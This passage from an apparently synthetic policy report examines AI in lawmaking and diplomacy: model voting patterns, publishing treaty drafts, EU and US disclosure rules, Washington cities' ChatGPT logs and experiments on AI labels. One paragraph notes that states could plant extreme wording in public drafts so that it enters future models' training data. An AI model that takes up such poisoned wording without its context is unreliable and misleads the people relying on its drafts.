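The American models voted with China and Russia against the United States far more often than the Chinese model did. GPT-5's record may reflect a readiness to agree more than a political position. It opposed only 1.2% of the resolutions (about 67), so its approval would be almost no use to a diplomat deciding whether to co-sponsor one. Each model voted once on each resolution, and newer versions may vote differently.

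Models also differ when they draft. Ricaud and Galushko (2026), in *Can AI agents make law?*, had models from six families write 40 constitutions for an imaginary community of AI agents. Nearly all the constitutions included similar core protections, such as due process, but each family had its own emphasis. Half of the clauses from Z-AI's model were about freedom of thought and expression, compared with 12% of those from GPT-OSS, an OpenAI model. The prompt didn't ask for provisions on humans, and the models tended to leave them out. A ministry that relies on one model to draft a fisheries treaty may likewise get a text that reflects that model's emphasis and lacks whatever the prompt left out, although such a treaty is very different from an imaginary constitution.

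Some of this dependence is avoidable. Small states could share a model through a regional body such as the Pacific Islands Forum, as Foloppe suggests. They could also run an open-weight model on their own computers, which would protect confidential texts and prevent unannounced updates. The model would still be biased, so they should compare its drafts with those of an unrelated model. Expertise is harder to replace. The Carnegie Council's *Large Language Models (LLMs) & Diplomacy* lists fading skills among the concerns about AI in diplomacy. A mission of three people is especially vulnerable, because it has only two others to rely on if one diplomat stops learning to read treaties.

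### Publishing the drafts

A small delegation that missed a change during negotiations could still find it afterwards if the drafts were public. Cafiero, Cointet and Mallard (2025), in *Digital Accountability can re-legitimate Multilateralism*, propose that international bodies publish successive drafts, with the changes marked, 6 to 12 months after talks close. Every document would have a date, a source and links to the versions before and after it. Records of Security Council resolutions would also name the sponsors of the main drafts. Translators would flag disputed terms, which might have caught *contrôler*. Anyone using AI to help generate text would keep the prompts and outputs.

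The Security Council keeps no verbatim record of its informal consultations, so the public usually sees only the final resolution and its sponsors. A sponsor's name is especially useful for text drafted with AI, because it gives readers a government to question about a clause, even if that government used a chatbot to write it.

The main objection, as with legislators' prompts, is that diplomats need privacy to try out compromises. Cafiero and colleagues reply that live talks would stay private, and that bodies could withhold sensitive passages if they recorded the reason. Cost is another problem, since many international organisations are short of money and some have no archive service. Most of the expense would come from translating and reviewing the drafts.

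Publishing drafts could also invite manipulation. A state might propose extreme wording that it expects others to reject, so that the text enters the preparatory works and, later, the training data of new models. Publishing each proposal's sponsor and outcome would help a tribunal see that the other states had rejected it, but a model trained on the documents might not connect the wording with its rejection.

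Under the proposal, drafts should be released a fixed time after each session instead of 12 months after talks close. A parliament should see the drafts before it votes on ratifying a treaty, and 12 months could be too long to wait. In November 2026 the countries in the autonomous weapons talks agreed to keep talking, without a firm commitment to limit the weapons, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). If drafts are released only after talks close, the September deletions could stay unpublished for years. Releasing drafts after each session would also give a delegation that couldn't keep up in September a chance to object at a later session.

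## Are disclosure rules adequate

Publishing successive treaty drafts would show which words changed during the talks, but not whether a model wrote them. As of December 2026, hardly anybody who drafts a binding text has a duty to disclose that. The closest requirement is in the European Union's AI Act, but its exception is broad enough to cover most laws. Much of what the public knows about AI in lawmaking comes from staff who accidentally pasted extra chatbot text into documents and from reporters who requested chat logs.

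### What EU law requires

Article 50(4) of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires deployers (professional users of AI, including public authorities) to tell readers when they have used AI to generate or alter text "published with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest". They must do so by the time readers first see the text. The rule applies according to the date of publication, so it can cover a text that AI drafted in June and a ministry published in September.

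The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain each part of that phrase. A text is published if a fairly large and open-ended group of people can read it, which excludes a memo on a ministry's internal network. It informs the public if it is meant to convey knowledge, opinions or facts. Matters of public interest include democratic processes and public administration. The examples that need a label include an AI summary of an article about a town council's decision and a storm warning on a weather service's social media account. None of the examples is a law, a bill or a draft regulation.

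Whether a statute is published to inform the public is open to argument. A statute exists mainly to bind people, but governments publish statutes so that people can find out what they require. An explanatory note or the preamble to a regulation is an easier case, since its main job is to explain. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question, because the European Commission's guidelines on transparency aren't binding. The European Commission (2026) approved their content on 20 July and put off formal adoption until the translations were ready. The web page that carries them, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), now describes them as adopted.

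The exception probably matters more than the definition. A deployer doesn't have to label text if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Under the European Commission's fairly strict reading, the reviewer must know the subject and examine the substance, with fact-checking as a minimum, so a spell-check or a quick approval isn't enough. If AI changes the substance after sign-off, the exception no longer applies. Whoever holds editorial responsibility must have final legal responsibility for publication, and the public must be able to find out who that is and how to contact them.

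A parliament with a good drafting office would easily meet these conditions and could publish an AI-drafted bill without a label. This is close to Norma Torres's view that someone must vouch for a bill whatever tool produced it. A council that published a chatbot's ordinance unread would not qualify, but the council itself is the first to judge that, and the public sees the same unlabelled text in both cases. Organisations can also sign the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which adds no duties beyond the Act. Signatories without established editorial procedures need a policy on human review, but don't have to document each review.

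A company that breaks the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms. An EU institution can be fined up to €750,000. Each member state decides how far fines apply to its own public bodies. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to a supervisory authority, but someone who reads an unlabelled text will rarely have such grounds.

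### Congress, the states and the agencies

The US House considered a disclosure rule in 2024. After a private meeting on AI that March, the Committee on House Administration published a list of guardrails. One was that there "should be considerations for disclosing when AI has contributed to legislative drafting", according to the committee's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy & Implementation* (2023), a series of reports that ran until late 2024. The committee didn't specify who would disclose this or to whom. In February, the House's chief administrative officer had stopped paying for ChatGPT Plus, so its users no longer had to submit a report to that office. The officer hoped more people would use it as a result.

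The House adopted an internal AI policy that September. Washington Post reporters obtained the current rules, and their account appears in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026). Staff may not give a chatbot constituents' personal information, make deepfakes, or use AI for personnel decisions or to finalise legislation. They may therefore use AI to help write a bill if a person finishes it, and no reported part of the policy requires that person to disclose the AI's involvement. Staff need a manager's approval for some other uses, such as talking points and letters to constituents, according to The Spokesman-Review's *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate*.

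House staff who break the rules can lose access to AI tools, lose their jobs, or face fines and prison, but nobody the Post interviewed knew of this happening. Detection depends largely on staff reporting themselves or a colleague. Most of those interviewed didn't know the rules, and a former senior aide said his own office "just had a free-for-all."

In March 2026 the Senate approved ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot for official work. 404 Media's *Here’s the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot for Use* reproduces the full memo, which lists "drafting and editing documents" among Copilot's uses. The memo doesn't require staff to disclose their use of AI. It refers them to the Senate's unpublished AI policy and to any rules in their own office. Some offices are strict. Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan doesn't let her staff use AI to generate final products such as floor speeches, and her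 office makes unannounced checks. These measures let her know what her staff are doing, but they don't inform other senators or the public.

The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that many state legislatures have no rules on AI. Amber Hulse, a South Dakota state senator who uses AI to write legislation, said that people start to recognize AI-written floor speeches by ear. Nobody can recognize AI drafting that way in a clause about property tax.

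The yearly inventories of federal agencies may show that an agency drafts with Copilot, but they don't have to identify the regulations it drafted.

The Inter-Parliamentary Union published guidelines for parliaments worldwide in December 2024. They treat transparency as an ethical principle, and each parliament decides whether to follow them. Turning such advice into a duty would be hard. For example, separate guidelines from the Westminster Foundation for Democracy, quoted by Bar-Siman-Tov, describe AI as "a bundle of different technologies, learning methods, system architectures, algorithms, and approaches". A disclosure rule based on that description would also cover the House's software for comparing a bill with existing law, so nearly every bill would need a notice.

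| Rules in December 2026 | Who tells whom | What and when | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | The AI's user tells readers | That AI generated or altered the text, by first sight, unless the review exception applies | Fines |
| US House policy | Staff ask a manager | Some planned uses, beforehand | Up to dismissal or worse, with no known case |
| US Senate policy | No published duty | Unknown | Unknown |
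| State legislatures | Often nobody | Often nothing | Often none |
| US agency inventories | Agencies tell the White House and the public | Kinds of AI use, yearly | No specific penalty |
| Inter-Parliamentary Union guidelines | Each parliament decides | Openness as a general principle | None |

### What Washington's city logs contained

Public-records laws offer an indirect route to disclosure, because a chat with a model about city business can be a public record. According to *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (Sanford, 2025), two public broadcasters asked nearly a dozen cities in Washington state for two years of ChatGPT logs. The thousands of pages they received came from "nearly every city department" in Bellingham and Everett, the two cities that answered fastest and most fully.

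State guidance calls for labels on AI-generated government documents, but none of the documents the reporters reviewed had one. In July 2024, Everett's IT department also told staff to label AI material "released to external audiences for the purpose of public policy decision making". The following spring, someone in the mayor's administration used a three-sentence prompt to generate a letter urging a congressman to co-sponsor a bill on police drones. The mayor, Cassie Franklin, sent it without a label. She told the reporters she thought people would want to know when government uses AI, and that she couldn't remember whether her staff had told her about this letter.

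The logs also cover text much closer to law. Planners in both cities used ChatGPT to update their comprehensive plans, which set out future development. In Washington, a city's zoning rules have to follow its comprehensive plan. ChatGPT repeatedly got percentages wrong while analysing housing costs in Everett by race, and a staffer noticed and objected. The council later approved updates that included large paragraphs of ChatGPT's output. The published plan doesn't appear to contain factual errors, so human review seems to have worked, at least for the facts.

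A label reading "produced with AI" on the plan would have left out a disagreement between a staffer and ChatGPT over public comments. The staffer asked ChatGPT to find the main themes in 29 comments, and it reported "significant concerns" about the pace of development. The staffer saw general support for more housing and higher density in the same comments, and told ChatGPT so. Residents who had written in would probably care much more about that exchange than about the label.

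Records requests have serious limits. They are slow (Seattle was still sending its logs in instalments when Sanford wrote), and they usually reveal AI use only after the decision has been made. Officials also know about the requests, and some of the logs end with an employee asking ChatGPT how to export a chat history, probably after hearing about the request. The federal Freedom of Information Act doesn't apply to Congress.

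### How long a chat log lasts

The request produced no chats from elected officials. Bellingham's mayor, Kim Lund, said she had used ChatGPT and Claude for work without logging in, so nothing was saved. Washington law requires officials to keep most records. Lund said her chats were "transitory", a term for short-lived material that officials can usually discard after use. She now makes sure she is logged in.

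The label may be fair for some of Lund's uses, such as proclamations and routine emails, but it would not suit a chat that produced a law. Governments are still deciding which chats it should cover. In January 2026 the Georgia AI Advisory Council (2026), a state body, listed three approaches to AI logs: treating them as transitory by default, having staff declare which ones are records, and classifying them for retention.

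Deleting chats after 90 days is cheap, but it would destroy the evidence about most laws before anyone needed it. Kingsland's city manager prompted ChatGPT for the data centre ordinance on 23 December 2025, and the council passed it on 9 March. Under a 90-day rule, the city would have deleted the chat on 23 March, two weeks after the vote and before anyone raised the lack of a public hearing.

When staff choose whether to keep the log, the person deciding is often the one the log could embarrass, and nobody knows at the time of drafting which clause will cause trouble.

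Classifying logs is the best of the three options if the classification depends on what happened to the text. A drafting office could keep every log until the vote, then keep those for enacted bills as long as the law is in force plus the time allowed for lawsuits, and delete the rest. This would work only if staff used an official account. A rule that treats a logged-out chat about a bill as a failure to keep records would give them a reason to do so.

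### Testing the rules on three texts

Suppose a city manager has a chatbot write a noise ordinance and puts it before the council without mentioning the chatbot. In most American cities, no rule would ensure that the council found out before the vote. Under guidance like Everett's, the ordinance should be labeled as AI-written, but Everett's staff often ignored the guidance, and Sanford reports no penalty. A records request could reveal the chatbot's role later, if the chat log survives and someone thinks to ask for it.

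In an EU city, Article 50(4) wouldn't cover the manager's private email to the council, because the email isn't published. It might cover the draft once the city posts it online with the agenda. The manager would then have to label the draft unless a knowledgeable person had reviewed the substance and the city held editorial responsibility. An obvious error, such as a reference to a zone that doesn't exist, would be decent evidence that nobody had done such a review. A resident could cite the error in a complaint, but would first have to suspect that AI was involved.

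Suppose an American agency decides on a rule and has a model write the preamble. The agency's AI inventory may mention, in general terms, that it uses AI for first drafts. The agency must publish the preamble but doesn't have to disclose how it was written. Someone who challenges the rule in court normally gets the official record behind it, which usually leaves out internal drafts, and the Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold many records of their deliberations. This could change if courts accept the argument that an agency must explain its use of a language model as it would its use of a pollution model.

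For now, disclosure depends on officials who are proud of the tool or staff who are worried about it. Stokel-Walker reports that Philip Wallach, a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, was shocked by how casually officials acknowledged drafting with AI and warned that it could expose their rules to legal challenge. If a judge strikes down a rule for this reason, other agencies may well become more careful, but they will probably also disclose less about their use of AI.

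The EU rule fits a preamble better than any other part of a regulation, because a preamble explains a public decision to the public. The agency would have to label an AI-drafted preamble only if no qualified official had properly reviewed it, so the public would not learn about AI's part in a preamble that had been reviewed.

Almost no disclosure rules cover a lobbyist's use of AI to draft legislation. Suppose a trade association uses Claude to write an amendment and gives it to a legislator, who introduces it unchanged. People who lobby Congress file quarterly reports on their clients and the issues they worked on, but they don't have to attach their drafts. The House's AI policy doesn't apply, because it governs House staff and the legislator's office hasn't used AI. Nobody can get the chat log through a records request to the government, because it belongs to a private association.

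Even the EU rule has a gap here. The association is a deployer, but it gave the text to one person and published nothing. Although the parliament publishes the amendment, it didn't decide to use AI, and the European Commission doesn't treat someone who only passes on another's AI text as a deployer. A regulator could argue that the association should have arranged a label because it knew the text would be published. That reading seems reasonable, but the guidelines give no example of such a case.

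### Objections to disclosure

Lund doubts that labels will be necessary, because "AI is becoming everywhere all the time". This is a good objection to a label that discloses only that AI was used. If 95 of the 100 bills in a session are labeled "drafted with AI", a legislator who has time to study only ten bills gets almost no help from the label in choosing which ones. California has had a similar problem with its cancer warnings, which appear on so many products and buildings that people stop noticing them.

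It is also hard to say how much AI use should trigger the duty to disclose. Simone Tarver, Everett's communications manager, separates AI-generated text, which a model produces "out of thin air", from AI-assisted text, which starts from existing documents or goes through substantial human changes. That distinction may work for a press release, but it would be a poor test for legislation. A chatbot could adapt an ordinance from another county's proposal in a minute, and the result would count as merely assisted because it started from an existing document.

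Stigma is a harder problem, because it gives people a reason to hide AI use, as Ramiro Rosário did until the mayor of Porto Alegre had signed his law. Experiments suggest he was right to expect some penalty. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona reported 13 experiments in 2025 in which participants consistently placed less trust in people and organisations that disclosed using AI in their work than in those that said nothing. This held for voluntary and compulsory disclosure, and across different wordings. But trust was lower still when somebody else exposed the AI use.

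As an invented example, a sponsor might lose 10 points of trust by disclosing AI use and 15 by being exposed for hiding it. Hiding it would then lose less trust on average unless the chance of exposure was above 10 ÷ 15, or about 67%. If the real chance was 5%, hiding it would lose an average of 0.75 points. Honest sponsors would therefore lose more trust than dishonest ones, and a legislature that wanted honesty would have to make exposure much more likely or disclosure less damaging.

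It is also unclear whether labels help readers. In another 2025 experiment, Isabel Gallegos, Robb Willer and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some saw a label naming an AI author, some saw one naming a human policy expert, and some saw no label. Nearly 95% of those given a label believed it. The arguments moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average, and the labels did not significantly change this effect or how accurate people thought the arguments were.

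Together, these results suggest that a bare label may reduce trust in the sponsor without making readers more careful with the text. Neither set of experiments used a bill or an ordinance, though, and legislators have staff, opponents and a vote to cast, so they might respond to a label by asking questions. Researchers could test this by giving councillors the same flawed draft with different disclosures and counting the flaws each group finds.

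An earlier experiment suggests why the wording might matter. In 2024 Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found that people rated news headlines labeled "AI-generated" as less accurate, even if the headlines were true or a person had written them. This was mainly because readers assumed AI had done the whole job. A notice that explains who did what should correct that assumption, although Schilke and Reimann's results suggest it wouldn't remove the penalty entirely.

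A disclosure rule that people can break unnoticed also needs a means of detection. Software that guesses from the wording whether AI wrote a text is unreliable for legal boilerplate. The AI Act instead requires vendors to put machine-readable marks in what their systems generate, including text. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. These marks may help identify a document copied whole, but a drafting office could easily destroy them by rewriting a clause in its own style.

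Publishing prompts raises a valid confidentiality concern, but the release of the Washington logs shows practical ways to address it. The cities blacked out details of an active police investigation and sensitive computer code before releasing the rest, and the broadcasters left out the names of individual employees. These steps would not protect a legislator's half-formed ideas, which is a good reason to keep a full record closed until there is a dispute.

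Rules that each office sets for itself can also put careful offices at a disadvantage. A Republican press secretary whose office limits AI told the Post that other offices had an unfair advantage, and that hers could produce far more opinion pieces if it relaxed its limits. If a disclosure rule applied to everyone, careful offices would at least not bear the burden alone.

### A label, a statement or a full record

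Disclosure can mean anything from a three-word notice to an archive. The House committee's footnote to its own guardrails falls somewhere in between. In it, the committee explained that people wrote the early drafts, an AI tool then helped with clarity and brevity, and people handled the later reviews and approvals. That is far better than "drafted with AI", but the committee named neither the tool nor a reviewer, so readers had to take the account on trust.

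A more useful statement for an invented noise ordinance might read:

> Claude adapted the noise limits in section 4 from the town of Milton's ordinance. Ana Reyes, the city planner, compared them with readings at three sites. Nobody has checked the fees in section 9.

A councillor can act on this disclosure before the vote. Reyes can bring the readings to the meeting, a resident can look up how Milton's limits worked out, and somebody can check the fees. Its last sentence is probably the most valuable, and a bare label would never contain it.

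The statement covers only what its author noticed. If Claude also changed "may" to "shall" in section 6 and Reyes missed it, the change would appear in a provenance record but not in the statement. The record has to include the exact prompts, however, not a summary. Bar-Siman-Tov disclosed asking ChatGPT for a definition of AI and printed the answer, but gave only the gist of the prompt, which he said was "more elaborate". That is ample for a definition in an article but wouldn't be enough for a disputed clause, because small changes in a prompt can change the result.

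| Form of disclosure | What it lets a reader check | What it leaves hidden | Most useful to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare label | Only whether the text has a label | Which parts AI wrote and whether anyone reviewed them | Someone deciding whether to request records |
| Statement of purpose and reviewer | Whether the named person did the stated checks, and which parts nobody checked | Choices that the reviewer missed | Legislators before a vote, and residents |
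| Full provenance record | Where each clause came from and what people changed | Why the model chose one word over another | An auditor or court after something goes wrong |

It seems best to replace the bare label with a short public statement before the vote and a full record that the drafting office keeps closed unless there is a dispute. The sponsor should have to provide the statement for every bill, whether or not AI was involved, and begin it with who supplied the wording. This would provide much of the disclosure missing for the lobbyist's draft, because the sponsor would have to name the trade association and pass on what it said about its use of AI. It would also reduce the stigma, since every sponsor would fill in the same form.

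Sponsors could still lie, or write "staff reviewed this" on everything. Random checks would help. If a legislature's clerk compared the statement with the record for 5% of bills, a sponsor of 20 bills would have about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of facing at least one check. The clerk would need access to the record but wouldn't have to publish it.

The sanction should fall on the sponsor and come early. A chamber could refuse to schedule a vote until the disclosure statement is complete, and discipline a member who files a false one. Delaying the vote would mainly inconvenience the sponsor, whereas Krell's proposed amendment would invalidate the law itself and harm people who had relied on it.
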